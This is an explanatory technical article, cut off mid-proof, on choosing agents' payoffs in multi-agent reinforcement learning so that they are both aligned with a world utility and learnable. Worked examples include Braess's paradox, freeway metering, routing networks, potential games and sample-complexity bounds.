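# Aligning agents' payoffs with a world utility in multi-agent reinforcement learning: the two requirements

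## The two requirements and why both must hold

In multi-agent reinforcement learning, several programs, called agents, learn by trial and error in a shared environment. Each agent acts, receives a number that rates how well it did, and adjusts its behaviour to get higher numbers later. The function that produces these numbers is the agent's payoff. The designer usually cares about the performance of the whole system, such as how much traffic a data network carries or how much scientific data a team of planetary rovers collects. The function that rates this performance is the world utility, written G. Because the agents learn from their payoffs, the designer has to choose payoffs that lead to a high G.

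Each agent must be able to learn to achieve its own payoff, and achieving that payoff must benefit the world utility. Tumer, Agogino and Wolpert (2002), in *Learning Sequences of Actions in Collectives of Autonomous Agents*, list these two requirements as the fundamental issues wherever many agents serve one goal and a central controller is impractical. They note that research on single agents had dealt extensively with the first requirement, while the second had received less attention. The usual ways to meet the second were to give every agent the world utility as its payoff or to add external mechanisms such as contracts and auctions.

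### Origins at NASA Ames

The two requirements go back to NASA's Ames Research Center in California, where David Wolpert, Kagan Tumer and several colleagues began publishing in 1999 on what they called collective intelligence. In *An Introduction to Collective Intelligence*, Wolpert and Tumer (1999) explain that a single learner in charge of a large system would have to search through far too many combinations of what the parts might do. If the designer splits the system among many agents, each one has only a small set of actions to explore, and ordinary reinforcement learning is workable. But the designer then has to turn the one function that rates the system into a separate function for each agent, one that the agent "can realistically hope to optimize" and that also serves the whole system.

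The emphasis shifted in the early papers. Wolpert, Wheeler and Tumer (1999), in *General Principles of Learning-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, put alignment first, requiring that the world utility increase whenever the payoffs do. Their second component dealt with agents that inadvertently "frustrate" one another, so that none of them achieves a large payoff. Wolpert and Tumer's longer survey of the same year gave more room to a different problem, which is that in a large system an agent's payoff may respond so weakly to its own actions that the agent cannot tell a good action from a bad one. By 2002 this problem was the reason for the requirement that agents be able to learn, and the phrase "work at cross-purposes" was used for the requirement that their payoffs serve G.

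Economists and regulators face a related task with less freedom. Antitrust law, for example, has to add penalties on top of what people already want. Wolpert and Tumer point out that software agents have no prior wants, so the designer can write the whole payoff.

### Four thousand drivers and a free link

In a road network, each requirement can fail while the other holds. This standard textbook example appears in *Modeling Network Traffic Using Game Theory* (Easley and Kleinberg, 2012). Every morning 4,000 drivers travel from S to E, through either A or B. Each of the narrow roads, S–A and B–E, takes x/100 minutes when x cars use it. The wide roads, A–E and S–B, each take 45 minutes regardless of traffic. Let each driver be a learning program whose payoff the designer can write, and let G be the negative of the average journey time, so that a shorter average means a higher G. With only these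 roads, the drivers split evenly and each travels for 20 + 45 = 65 minutes.

Now a link opens from A to B that takes no time to cross. S–A takes at most 40 minutes, even with every car on it, so reaching B through A is always faster than taking the 45-minute road from S to B. B–E also takes at most 40 minutes, so going from A to E through B is always faster than taking the 45-minute road. Every driver who wants a short journey therefore takes S–A–B–E, and the journey lasts 40 + 40 = 80 minutes. The German mathematician Dietrich Braess described this effect in 1968, and it is now called Braess's paradox. The 80-minute state is a Nash equilibrium, a joint choice from which no agent can raise its own payoff by changing only its own action.

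The link does harm only when too many drivers use it. If the designer could choose every driver's route, the best plan would send 500 drivers over the link and slightly improve on the old average.

| State of the network | Drivers on S–A–E | Drivers on S–B–E | Drivers on S–A–B–E | Average journey (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Link closed | 2,000 | 2,000 | none | 65 |
| Link open, each driver minimises its own time | 0 | 0 | 4,000 | 80 |
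| Link open, lowest possible average | 1,750 | 1,750 | 500 | 64.7 |

### A payoff that agents can learn but that lowers G

Suppose the designer gives each driver a selfish payoff, one that depends only on its own journey time. In the 80-minute state, a driver who switches to S–A–E takes 85 minutes, 5 more than before. The other 3,999 cars on B–E each save a hundredth of a minute, or 39.99 driver-minutes in total. The switch saves the population 34.99 driver-minutes overall, but it lowers the switching driver's payoff, so a selfish learner does not switch.

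Whether a driver's selfish payoff conflicts with G depends on which routes the other drivers take. Starting from the even split, the first driver to try the link shortens its own journey by 24.99 minutes and adds a total of 20 driver-minutes to the journeys of the 2,000 cars already on B–E, so G rises a little. If the link draws drivers equally from both routes, the average journey time falls until 500 drivers use the link, returns to 65 minutes when 1,000 do, and then climbs to 80. A designer who checked the selfish payoff only while few drivers used the link would therefore miss the conflict.

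Better learning would not help, because these drivers can already learn easily which route is quicker. Suppose each of the other drivers has a 5 per cent chance of trying S–A–E each day, as learners do when they explore, so that about 200 of them take it, give or take 14. S–A–B–E then takes 78 minutes, with a typical daily variation of 8 seconds, and S–A–E takes 85. A driver needs only one trip on each route to learn that S–A–B–E is quicker, but choosing it lowers G.

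Data networks have the same structure, and there the designer does own the agents. A router that runs a shortest-path algorithm sends each packet along the route with the least delay for that packet, without accounting for the delay it adds to other packets. In *Collective Intelligence, Data Routing and Braess' Paradox*, Wolpert and Tumer give a six-traveller network in which a new link raises each traveller's delay from 83 units to 92.

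An earlier simulation separates this fault from any difficulty in learning. In *Using Collective Intelligence to Route Internet Traffic*, Wolpert, Tumer and Frank (1999) gave shortest-path routers full knowledge of the recent load on every other router, so ignorance could not explain a poor result. These routers still performed about 12.5 per cent worse than the optimum, while routers with the same knowledge and a payoff derived from the total delay reached it. Both simulated networks were small and had a built-in bottleneck, so the 12.5 per cent figure can't be generalised to the internet. The comparison is still clean, because the two sets of routers differed only in what they tried to minimise.

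### An aligned payoff that agents can hardly learn from

The obvious fix is to use G itself, which measures average journey time, as every driver's payoff. This is called a team payoff, and it is aligned because it is the same function as the world utility. The driver who switches from S–A–B–E to S–A–E now gets a higher payoff. But the 34.99 driver-minutes saved, averaged over 4,000 drivers, come to about half a second in an 80-minute journey.

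A difference of half a second would be enough to show the driver which route is better if nothing else varied. But with the same 5 per cent of drivers exploring, the average journey time varies from day to day by about 6.4 seconds, some fourteen times the effect of the driver's own choice. The driver would need roughly 1,500 days on each route, or about eight years in total, before the difference between them reached twice its standard error. Even that estimate assumes that the other drivers behave the same way throughout, when they are learning too.

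Tumer and colleagues compare the team payoff to stock options. Options align an employee's pay with the company's performance, but they usually work better in small companies than in large ones, where employees can hardly see how their own decisions affect the share price.

Their experiment shows both faults. Ten agents move about a 10-by-10 grid and collect tokens worth between 0 and 1, with ten moves per episode. A collected token is gone until the next episode, and G is the total value the group collects. Agents with the selfish payoff did worse than agents that moved at random, because they all made for the same valuable tokens. Agents with the team payoff did better but learned slowly. Both groups got worse early in training as they picked up wrong habits, and only the team-payoff agents recovered. With 100 agents on a 32-by-32 grid, the team payoff was even harder to learn from, as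 the arithmetic of the road network would suggest. Ten agents trained with either of two other payoffs, which measured each agent's own contribution to the total, came close to the best possible result.

### Why coupling causes the trouble

Neither fault would arise if every driver had a separate road. Each journey time would then depend only on that driver's choice, and G would be the sum of 4,000 separate results, up to a constant factor. The selfish payoff would meet both requirements, because anything that shortened a driver's own journey would raise G, and no other driver's behaviour would affect that driver's payoff. Such a system is uncoupled, whereas in a coupled system one agent's actions change the value of other agents' actions.

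The road network is a coupled system because each driver's journey time depends on what the others do. It can easily be mistaken for an uncoupled one because its G is also built from a sum of individual journey times. Wolpert and Tumer illustrate this with a rush-hour freeway. The total would fall if every driver's journey became shorter, but drivers who each pursue a short journey still jam the road.

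Coupling also makes the two requirements conflict. Wolpert and Tumer show that a payoff is perfectly learnable, in the sense that no other agent's behaviour affects it, only if it depends on the agent's own state alone. On the roads, such a payoff would assign one fixed value to S–A–E and another to S–A–B–E, whatever the traffic. No such payoff can be aligned with G. When everyone is on S–A–B–E, moving one driver to S–A–E raises G. When the drivers split evenly and the link is empty, moving one driver from S–A–E to S–A–B–E raises G by the equivalent of 4.99 driver-minutes. Whichever route the payoff ranks higher, the ranking is wrong in one of these two states. In Wolpert and Tumer's own example, two agents each control a number, and G is the product of the two. Whether an agent should raise its number depends on the sign of the other agent's number, and a payoff that depends only on the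 agent's own number cannot reflect that.

The designer of a coupled system therefore usually cannot meet both requirements fully, but can come close. Difference payoffs, which subtract from G a baseline that does not depend on the agent's own action, keep the alignment exact and remove much of the noise. The amount of coupling also matters. In the token-collecting experiment, the selfish payoff gave acceptable results with very few agents on the grid, since they seldom got in each other's way, but its performance fell quickly as their number grew.

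### Three factors behind a high G

Tumer and colleagues also show how the probability of a high G depends on the two requirements. They first need a common scale for functions as different as one driver's journey time and the average for the whole network. They define an agent's intelligence as the share of its possible actions that would have done no better than the one it took, with all other agents' actions held fixed. A value of 1 means that the agent could not have done better by changing only its own action. Intelligence can be calculated for any function, so each agent has one value for its own payoff and another for the world utility.

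Write s for everything the designer controls, which here means the choice of payoffs. Write p for the list of all agents' scores by their payoffs, and w for the list of their scores by the world utility. Then

P(G | s) = ∫∫ P(G | w, s) · P(w | p, s) · P(p | s) dp dw

The term P(p | s) is the chance that the agents do well by their payoffs, and it is high when the payoffs are easy to learn from. The term P(w | p, s) is the chance that agents who do well by their payoffs also do well by G, which depends on how well the payoffs are aligned with G. If the two lists of scores are equal in every possible state, the payoffs are exactly aligned. The remaining term, P(G | w, s), is the chance that G is high when every agent does well by it.

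The 80-minute state shows how the two lists differ. S–A–B–E is the quickest of a driver's three routes, so every driver scores 1 by the selfish payoff. By the world utility it is the worst of the three, so every driver scores one third, since only the route taken counts as no better than itself. The selfish payoff therefore has an excellent P(p | s) but a very poor P(w | p, s). With the team payoff the two lists always agree, but drivers have little chance of reaching high scores.

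A designer can meet both requirements and still get a mediocre G, because agents that each do their best by G may settle in a state that only a joint change could improve. Suppose two robots can each carry a chair, worth 2 points, or carry a table together, worth 10. If both are carrying chairs, G is 4, and a robot that switches to the table alone lowers it to 2. Both robots therefore score 1 by the world utility, and neither switches to the table. The road network has no such traps, because each extra car on a narrow road adds more to the total time than the one before, so any state that no single driver can improve is also the best overall. For systems that do have traps, Tumer and colleagues point to search methods such as simulated annealing, which accepts some changes that lower G early on and fewer later.

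The equation is an identity of probability theory, so it holds for every system and no experiment could refute it. Its usefulness depends on whether addressing the three terms separately helps in practice. *Improving Search Algorithms by Using Intelligent Coordinates* (Wolpert, Tumer and Bandari, 2003) tried this on bin packing, where the task is to fit items of different sizes into as few bins as possible. Each agent chose the bin for one of 20 items, and all the methods used a smoothed version of the bin count.

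| Method | Terms it addresses | Average bins after 200 steps | Runs within one bin of the best |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference payoff with annealing | all three | 3.32 ± 0.22 | 72% |
| Difference payoff | learning, alignment | 3.52 ± 0.20 | 64% |
| Annealing alone | search | 6.00 ± 0.19 | 0% |
| Team payoff | alignment | 7.84 ± 0.15 | 0% |
| Team payoff with annealing | alignment, search | 7.84 ± 0.17 | 0% |

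The team payoff and the difference payoff are both exactly aligned, so the gap of more than four bins between them comes from a difference in how well the agents could learn. The evidence for the search term is much weaker. Annealing improved the result with the difference payoff by 0.2 bins, which is within the margin of error, and made no difference with the team payoff. Wolpert and colleagues write that the worst methods were those that addressed only one term, but in this table the team payoff with annealing addresses two terms and still does worse than annealing alone. They attribute a similar result in their other bin-packing runs to the extra tuning that annealing had received.

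## Checking that payoffs are aligned with the world utility

A designer can check whether payoffs are aligned with G before any agent starts to learn, because alignment depends only on the payoffs, G and how the system responds to actions. The designer changes one agent's action, keeps the other agents' actions fixed, and compares the effect on that agent's payoff with the effect on G. The payoffs are aligned if every such change, by any agent, moves that agent's payoff and G in the same direction or leaves both unchanged. Wolpert and Tumer call such a system "factored".

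### The sign condition

For an agent with payoff g, write a for its own action and r for the actions of all the other agents. The payoff is aligned if, for every r and every pair of actions a and a′,

sgn[g(a, r) − g(a′, r)] = sgn[G(a, r) − G(a′, r)]

The function sgn gives +1 for a positive number, −1 for a negative number and 0 for zero. Only the direction of a change matters, so a change that raises G by 1,000 may raise the payoff by 0.01. A change that leaves G the same must also leave the payoff the same. Wolpert, Wheeler and Tumer (1999), in *Collective Intelligence for Control of Distributed Dynamical Systems*, write an equivalent condition using "at least as high" instead of signs. They stress that it covers only changes by one agent at a time and ignores the effect on other agents' payoffs.

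In a system that runs over many steps, the designer holds the other agents fixed only at the moment one agent changes its action. Their later responses count as effects of that change. For example, if a router sends its packets down a different link, the queues at other routers change, and those routers may then pick different links. The designer has to compare the payoff and G after all these effects have occurred.

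### Which payoffs are aligned

Wolpert and Tumer also prove exactly which payoffs meet the condition. They are the ones with the form

g(a, r) = Φ(r, G(a, r))

where Φ strictly increases as G increases. Φ may be a different function of G for each combination r of the other agents' actions, but the agent's own action can affect its payoff only through G.

To prove one direction, suppose the payoff has this form. If the other agents' actions stay fixed, r is constant, so the payoff is a single increasing function of G. The payoff therefore rises, falls or stays the same exactly when G does.

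Conversely, suppose the sign condition holds. For a fixed combination r, two actions that produce the same G must have the same payoff, because the condition covers ties. Each value of G that the agent can produce therefore has exactly one payoff, and by the sign condition this payoff increases with G. This mapping from G to payoff is Φ for that r, and repeating the construction for every r gives the whole function.

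The theorem allows many different payoffs. The simplest is the team payoff, where Φ equals G. The designer can also multiply G by a positive factor, or add or subtract any amount, as long as the factor and the amount depend only on the other agents' actions. An aligned payoff can therefore look strange. Suppose two agents each choose A or B, and G is 10 if both choose A, 5 if both choose B and 0 otherwise. An aligned payoff for agent 1 could be G/10 when agent 2 chooses A and 90 + 2G when agent 2 chooses B.

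| Agent 1's choice | Agent 2's choice | G | Agent 1's lopsided payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | A | 10 | 1 |
| B | A | 0 | 0 |
| A | B | 0 | 90 |
| B | B | 5 | 100 |

Agent 1's payoff is 100 at (B, B) and only 1 at (A, A), even though G is twice as high at (A, A). The payoff is still aligned with G, because agent 1 can't move between those two states by changing only its own action. Whichever action agent 2 takes, agent 1 gets a higher payoff by matching it, and matching also raises G.

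Rewarding an agent for its own action is riskier. Suppose agent 1's payoff is G plus a bonus for choosing B. With a bonus of 6, agent 1 still does best by matching agent 2. It gets 10 rather than 6 when agent 2 chooses A, and 11 rather than 0 when agent 2 chooses B. With a bonus of 12, agent 1 gets 12 from B even when agent 2 chooses A, so it chooses B and G falls from 10 to 0. A payoff with a bonus stays aligned only if it always puts the agent's actions in the same order as G does.

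Wolpert and Tumer require the condition only for histories that the system can produce. A designer who knows how the system behaves can therefore use a wider range of payoffs. Without that knowledge, the designer can still guarantee alignment by giving the payoff this form for every history.

The lopsided payoff does cause trouble when agent 1 has to act without knowing what agent 2 will do. Suppose agent 2 chooses A four times in five, whatever agent 1 does. G then averages 8 if agent 1 chooses A and 1 if it chooses B. But the lopsided payoff averages 18.8 for A and 20 for B, so a learner that maximises its average payoff settles on B. The theorem doesn't rule this out, because it compares single histories, not averages. Adding to G or subtracting from it an amount that depends only on the other agents' actions can't cause this problem, since it shifts the averages for A and B equally. A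 designer choosing among aligned payoffs therefore has good reason to use G plus or minus such an amount.

### Why it is not enough that the payoffs add up to G

Payoffs need to be checked for alignment even when G is their sum. With such a G, any change that raises every agent's payoff also raises G. Wolpert and colleagues call this a reasonable-looking test of alignment but reject it, because systems that pass it can still "quickly evolve to a minimum of world utility."

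Wolpert and Tumer's rush-hour freeway is such a system, as an example with invented numbers shows. Ten drivers are waiting to join a freeway. Each can enter at once or wait for a metering light, a traffic signal on the ramp that spaces the cars out. A driver who enters at once saves 3 minutes but delays each of the other nine by 1 minute. Each driver's payoff is the time they save compared with everyone waiting, and G is the sum of the ten payoffs.

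| Drivers who enter at once | Payoff of each driver who enters | Payoff of each driver who waits | G |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 3 | −1 | −6 |
| 5 | −1 | −5 | −30 |
| 10 | −6 | – | −60 |

A driver gains 3 minutes by entering at once, whatever the others do. The others lose 9 minutes in total, so each driver who does this lowers G by 6. If ten learners each improve their own payoff, G therefore falls from its highest possible value to its lowest. The sum passes the test throughout. Going back from ten impatient drivers to none would raise every payoff by 6 and G by 60, but no single driver can make that change. Every change a single driver can make hurts somebody, so the test does not cover it. Wolpert and colleagues found a similar decline in a simulated bar where the agents' payoffs added up to G.

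The test is enough when no agent can gain at another's expense. Wolpert and Tumer give the example of a computational market, in which programs trade resources. Each program's payoff depends only on the goods it holds, contracts guarantee that agreed trades take place, and programs accept only trades that raise their own payoffs. Both sides of a trade then gain and no other program loses, so the world utility G never falls below its starting value, though it may still end up far from the best possible value.

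The same reasoning applies to methods that learn to split a shared value among agents. QMIX, a widely used one, estimates the value of a joint action as an increasing function of separate values, one for each agent. Kim, Van Stralen and colleagues (2022), in *Disentangling Successor Features for Coordination in Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning*, credit it with full alignment. This is because each agent's value depends only on what that agent observes and does. When one agent changes its action, the other agents' values stay the same, so the estimate can't fall if that agent's own value rises. However, the agents' values are aligned only with the estimate, which may be wrong where the true value doesn't have this form, as with Wolpert and Tumer's product of two numbers.

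*Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Agent-Specific Preference* (2026) also describes the global reward as an increasing function of the agents' local rewards, and presents this as sufficient for alignment. But these local rewards depend on the whole state and on every agent's action, so even with an increasing function, one agent's gain can be another's loss, as it is for the ten drivers. The argument also puts a lower bound on the change in the other agents' combined rewards, and alignment depends on how tight that bound is. If the global reward is a plain sum, it rises only when the other agents together lose less than the first one gains.

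### What aligned payoffs do not guarantee

When payoffs are aligned, agents cannot lower G by changing their actions one at a time to raise their own payoffs, but G may still be far below its maximum. In the game with A and B, suppose both agents choose B, so that G is 5. If one agent alone switches to A, G falls to 0, and so that agent's payoff must also fall if it is aligned. (B, B) is therefore a Nash equilibrium under every aligned payoff, although G would be twice as high at (A, A). The robots that carry chairs and never try the table are stuck in the same way.

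Exploration does little to help agents leave a poor equilibrium. Suppose both agents have the team payoff and usually choose B, but try A in 5 per cent of rounds. An agent that tries A gets 10 only when its partner tries A in the same round, so A earns 0.5 on average and B earns 4.75. An agent would do better with A only if its partner chose A more than a third of the time. With the lopsided payoff, agent 1 would do better with A only if its partner chose A more than ten elevenths of the time. Choosing a different aligned payoff can therefore make a poor equilibrium easier or harder to leave, but can't remove the equilibrium.

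Some early papers overstate this. In their paper on data routing, Wolpert and Tumer write that optimal global behaviour in a factored system "corresponds to" a Nash equilibrium. Any state with the highest possible G is an equilibrium, because no agent can improve on it, but an equilibrium can also have a lower G, as (B, B) shows.

Their survey describes the equilibria of a factored system as local maxima of G, but this description can also fail when actions are continuous. Suppose two agents choose numbers x and y between −1 and 1, and G = 4xy − x² − y². If both choose 0, neither can raise G alone, since G would become −x² or −y². But if both move to 0.1, G rises from 0 to 0.02. An equilibrium is a maximum only with respect to changes by one agent, so a small joint change may still raise G.

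Aligned payoffs also allow one agent's gain to reduce another agent's payoff by any amount. Suppose agent 1 has the lopsided payoff and chooses A, while agent 2 switches from B to A. G rises from 0 to 10, so any aligned payoff for agent 2 also rises, but agent 1's payoff drops from 90 to 1. Similarly, a choice that raises an agent's payoff now may reduce its payoff later. For software agents this is usually harmless, because the payoff is only a training signal and the designer cares about G. It matters when payoffs are money or something else that the agents already want.

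Alignment also doesn't help if the designer has chosen the wrong G. Any two actions with the same G must have the same payoff, so agents ignore whatever G leaves out. In an example from Wolpert and Tumer's routing work, G counts only the cost of the traffic now on the network, and all routers act to minimise that total. No router gains at another's expense, but they all ignore traffic that has yet to arrive. In the simulated network, a router's cost depends on its average load over a recent period, so packets sent now also raise the cost of later ones. Wolpert and Tumer prove that this policy can give a higher average cost over time than necessary.

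### Potential games

Game theorists study the same structure as potential games, which Rosenthal introduced in 1973 and Monderer and Shapley developed in 1996. An exact potential is a function of the joint action that changes by the same amount as any agent's payoff when only that agent changes its action. An ordinal potential only has to change in the same direction as the payoff. *Existence of Pure Strategy Nash Equilibria in Finite Noncooperative Games* (2026) defines an ordinal potential by a condition equivalent to the sign condition, with an arbitrary function W in place of G. Payoffs are therefore aligned exactly when G is an ordinal potential of the game they define.

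A game can have a potential even when its payoffs are not aligned with G. In the game with ten drivers, a driver who enters at once always gains 3 minutes, so three times the number of drivers who enter is an exact potential. As the drivers raise their own payoffs, this potential rises to 30 and G falls to −60. A game theorist usually starts with the payoffs and looks for a potential, but the designer of a multi-agent system starts with G and has to find payoffs that make G the potential.

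As in other potential games, agents with aligned payoffs eventually reach a Nash equilibrium if they switch one at a time to actions that raise their own payoffs and the number of joint actions is finite. Each switch raises G, so the system can never return to an earlier state. The switches must therefore stop, and they can stop only when no agent can raise its payoff by switching alone. The proof puts no useful limit on how long this takes, because it rules out only repeated joint actions, and a hundred agents with two actions each have about 10³⁰ of them.

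If all agents switch simultaneously, they may never reach an equilibrium. Suppose agent 1 starts with A and agent 2 with B. Agent 1 does best to switch to B and agent 2 to A, so they arrive at (B, A). In the next round they switch back, and G stays at 0 indefinitely. This happens under every aligned payoff, because each agent chooses what would have been best against its partner's last action. If only one of them switched, they would match immediately.

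Ashkenazi-Golan, Mergoni Cecchelli and Plumb (2025), in *Simultaneous Best-Response Dynamics in Random Potential Games*, studied how common such cycles are. They drew the potential of each joint action at random and let all players choose their best reply to the previous round. They proved that two players with sufficiently many actions almost always end up in a cycle of two states. The probability of reaching such a cycle within 16 rounds is at least 99 per cent. As in the game with A and B, the players miss the two equilibria that they would reach if only one of them moved.

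In simulations with three or more players, however, play usually reached an equilibrium, and the probability of this approached 1 as the number of actions grew. The results also held when the players' payoffs were only highly correlated, which is encouraging for designers who can't align payoffs exactly. For three or more players, Ashkenazi-Golan and colleagues also compared best replies with softmax policy gradient, a gradual learning method. The gradual learners took much longer to reach an equilibrium, but tended to reach one with a moderately higher payoff. Real systems are less random than these games, and learners rarely switch to an exact best reply, so the probabilities don't apply to them directly. But the results show that convergence depends on when agents update as well as on what they maximise.

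### Measuring partial alignment

Exact alignment is often out of reach, so a designer needs to know how far a payoff falls short of it. Agogino and Tumer (2005), in *Multi-Agent Reward Analysis for Learning in Noisy Domains*, define the degree of factoredness, or degree of alignment, as the share of an agent's possible changes on which its payoff and G agree. For an agent that now takes action a and has n alternatives a′, the degree is

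F(a, r) = (1/n) Σ u[(g(a, r) − g(a′, r)) · (G(a, r) − G(a′, r))]

The sum runs over the alternatives, with the other agents' actions r held fixed. The function u is 1 if its argument is positive and 0 otherwise, so each alternative counts as 1 if the payoff and G move in the same direction.

A small network from Wolpert and Tumer's routing paper, with invented costs, shows how to compute it. Source X sends one packet through either the left router or a shared router, and source Y sends one through either the shared router or the right router. A packet costs 6 through the left router and 7 through the right router. The shared router costs 2 for one packet, or 5 each for two. Each source's payoff is the negative of its own packet's cost, and G is the negative of the total cost.

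| Change by one source | Its own cost | Total cost | Do payoff and G agree? |
|---|---|---|---|
| X moves from left to shared, Y uses right | 6 → 2 | 13 → 9 | yes |
| X moves from left to shared, Y uses shared | 6 → 5 | 8 → 10 | no |
| Y moves from right to shared, X uses left | 7 → 2 | 13 → 8 | yes |
| Y moves from right to shared, X uses shared | 7 → 5 | 9 → 10 | no |

The payoff and G agree on two of the four changes, so the average degree is 50 per cent. (The same changes in reverse give the same answers.) But the degree is 0 in the state where the agents settle. The shared router always gives each source a lower cost, so both sources end up using it and the total cost is 10, although 8 was possible. Each source then has one alternative, and the payoff and G disagree on both alternatives.

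If a change leaves G the same, the product in the formula is zero, so the change counts as a disagreement even if the payoff also stays the same. Agogino and Tumer write that the team payoff has a degree of 1, but by their formula this is true only if every change alters G. A designer who uses the formula should count a change that leaves both functions the same as an agreement, in line with the sign condition.

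Kim and colleagues later changed the formula in a way that matters more. Agogino and Tumer's version compares only states that differ in one agent's part, whereas theirs sums over all pairs of joint moves. It therefore also counts changes that no agent can make alone, and it can give a harmful payoff a high score. In the ten-driver example, the payoff and G disagree on every change that a driver can make alone, so the correct degree is 0. Over all pairs of the 1,024 possible states, they agree 55 per cent of the time, mainly because a driver's payoff and G both rise when more of the other drivers wait. The formula can also score an aligned payoff too low. The lopsided payoff is exactly aligned, but it agrees with G on only three of the six pairs of different states. Kim and colleagues tune their own method for learnability and not for this score, so the mistake is more of a danger to anyone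 who copies the formula.

Large systems have too many joint actions to check them all, but a designer can estimate the degree of alignment by sampling. Agogino and Tumer let simulated planetary rovers act at random and recorded the states they reached. For each recorded state, the designer replaces one agent's action with an alternative, keeps the other agents' actions fixed, and recalculates that agent's payoff and G. The estimate is the share of these comparisons in which the payoff and G change in the same direction. With 1,000 independent comparisons and 90 per cent agreement, the standard error is about one percentage point. The designer needs a simulator or a formula for G, because each comparison involves an action that the agent did not take.

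Random actions may also lead to states that trained agents rarely reach. Agogino and Tumer note that states recorded during learning could give a different result if trained agents behave very differently from random ones. Their preliminary analysis found little difference for the rovers. For the two sources in the small network, though, random choices would give a degree of about 50 per cent and trained behaviour would give 0. Wolpert and Tumer advise putting more weight on alignment as the agents approach an equilibrium, so that they don't settle into the wrong one. A designer who follows this advice would repeat the sampling late in training. Recording how much G changes in each comparison would also help, since a disagreement that lowers G by a fraction of a point affects the degree as much as one that lowers it by a thousand.

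The comparisons can also be used to train a payoff. *Optimas* (2025) does this for compound AI systems, in which several components, such as language models and software tools, pass their results to one another. Each component has a local reward function, which should rank any two of its possible outputs in the same order as the reward for the whole system. To rank two outputs, Optimas runs the later components on each one, holds fixed the outputs of all components that don't depend on it, and averages the final reward over several runs. It then trains the local reward function on these ranked pairs. When the components change, Optimas collects new pairs and updates the local reward functions, because the correct rankings may have changed too.

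## Checking that agents can learn from their payoffs

Drivers with the team payoff could hardly learn, because the effects of everyone else's actions hid the effects of their own. Wolpert and Tumer call the ratio of these two effects learnability. Before training, a designer can estimate it with the same simulator used to check alignment.

### The agent's own effect against everyone else's

Write g for the agent's payoff, a for its action and r for the actions of all the other agents. The learnability of g in the state (a, r) is

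λ(a, r) = E|g(a′, r) − g(a, r)| / E|g(a, r′) − g(a, r)|

The designer randomly redraws the agent's own action in the numerator and everyone else's actions in the denominator, keeping the remaining actions fixed each time. E is the average over many such draws. Kim and colleagues write the ratio in this form, while Wolpert and Tumer's original uses integrals and also counts the later effects of each change. A ratio of 1 means that the agent's own choice moves its payoff as much as all the other agents do together. If the other agents have no effect on the payoff, the denominator is 0 and the learnability is infinite.

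Suppose 100 agents each choose 0 or 1 at random, and G is the number of ones. In a typical state, 50 of the other 99 agents have chosen 1. Redrawing one agent's choice changes G by 1 half the time, so the numerator is 0.5. Redrawing the other 99 choices changes G by 3.98 on average. The team payoff, which is G itself, therefore has a learnability of 0.5/3.98, or about 0.13. A payoff that counts only the agent's own choice has the same numerator but no noise. In this example it is also aligned, because an agent that switches from 0 to 1 always adds 1 to G.

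Under the team payoff, the other agents' choices make G vary from round to round with a standard deviation of about 5, while the agent's own choice changes G by 1. The agent needs about 400 rounds before the difference between its average payoffs for choosing 0 and choosing 1 reaches twice its standard error. All the agents can learn from the same rounds, but the number of rounds they need grows in proportion to the number of agents.

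| Agents | Standard deviation caused by the others | Learnability of the team payoff | Rounds needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.5 | 0.41 | 36 |
| 100 | 5.0 | 0.13 | 396 |
| 1,000 | 15.8 | 0.040 | 3,996 |
| 10,000 | 50.0 | 0.013 | 39,996 |

Wolpert and Tumer point to another problem with low learnability, which remains even after the agent has finished learning. The agent has to act without knowing what the others are about to do, so if its payoff depends heavily on them, the action that is best on average may be poor in the actual state. Letting the agent observe some of the others' behaviour reduces both problems. The designer can account for these observations in the ratio by redrawing the others' actions only in ways that fit what the agent has observed.

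### Why only comparisons at the same state mean anything

For actions that vary continuously, Wolpert and Tumer also define a gradient version:

λ(a, r) = ‖∂g/∂a‖ / ‖∂g/∂r‖

The numerator is the slope of the payoff as the agent slightly changes its own action, and the denominator is the overall slope as the other agents change theirs. When the team payoff is the number of ones, treated as a continuous sum, every slope is 1, so the gradient learnability is 1/√99, or about 0.10.

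A learnability value means little by itself. If the designer records one rover's speed in kilometres per hour instead of metres per second, the slope for that rover and its learnability both shrink by a factor of 3.6, although the learning problem is the same. The version with redrawn actions avoids this, but it depends on how the designer draws the actions. Both versions can also vary from state to state. For example, when 60 of the other 99 agents have chosen 1, the team payoff has a learnability of only 0.05, because redrawing their actions usually brings their total back towards 50.

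These influences affect two payoffs alike if the designer compares them at the same state, with the same units and the same draws. Wolpert and Tumer therefore use learnability only to choose between payoffs. They also advise averaging the gradient version of learnability over a region, because it drops to zero wherever the agent's action is already the best and the payoff is flat.

Multiplying a payoff by a constant does not change its learnability, even if the constant is so small that rounding or sensor noise then hides the agent's effect completely. *Collectives for the Optimal Combination of Imperfect Objects* therefore recommends raising learnability only as long as this does not weaken the agent's own effect.

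In the simulated bar of Wolpert and colleagues, comparing the learnability of two payoffs identified the better one, but the ratio between them did not predict how much time it would save. Each week, 168 agents each choose one of seven nights to attend, and a night contributes most to G when six agents come. A difference payoff was about 11 times as learnable as the team payoff, and both eventually led to the best possible G. When only one night counted, the team payoff took 1,250 weeks to get there, five times as long as the difference payoff. When all seven nights counted equally, it took 6,500 weeks, more than 30 times as long.

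### The fewest trials a global reward allows

A better algorithm might need fewer than 400 rounds for the 100 agents. But Bagnell and Ng, in *On Local Rewards and Scaling Distributed Reinforcement Learning* (2005), proved a limit for every algorithm that learns only from the global reward, even a central one that chooses all the agents' actions.

Their proof uses a very simple problem. Each of n agents has two actions, of which one earns a local reward of 1 and the other earns 0. The global reward is the average of the local rewards, and each trial lasts one step. For any fixed ε below 0.05, an algorithm that has to come within ε of the best average reward on every such problem needs at least

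m ≥ (0.32n + log(1/4)) / log(n + 1)

trials, where log is the natural logarithm.

The proof works by counting the policies that the algorithm could produce. The global reward has only n + 1 possible values, from 0 to 1 in steps of 1/n. After m trials, the algorithm has received one of at most (n + 1)^m sequences of rewards. If it uses no random numbers, each sequence leads to exactly one final policy, so it can produce at most (n + 1)^m policies.

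Now let a separate coin toss decide which action is right for each agent. Any fixed policy then scores 0.5 on average, and is very unlikely to score close to 1 when there are many agents. Hoeffding's inequality bounds the probability that an average of independent draws is far from its expected value. Here, it implies that a fixed policy scores at least 1 − 2ε with probability at most exp(−2(0.5 − 2ε)²n). Since ε is below 0.05, 0.5 − 2ε is above 0.4, and this probability is below exp(−0.32n). The probability that at least one of the algorithm's possible policies scores that well is then below (n + 1)^m · exp(−0.32n).

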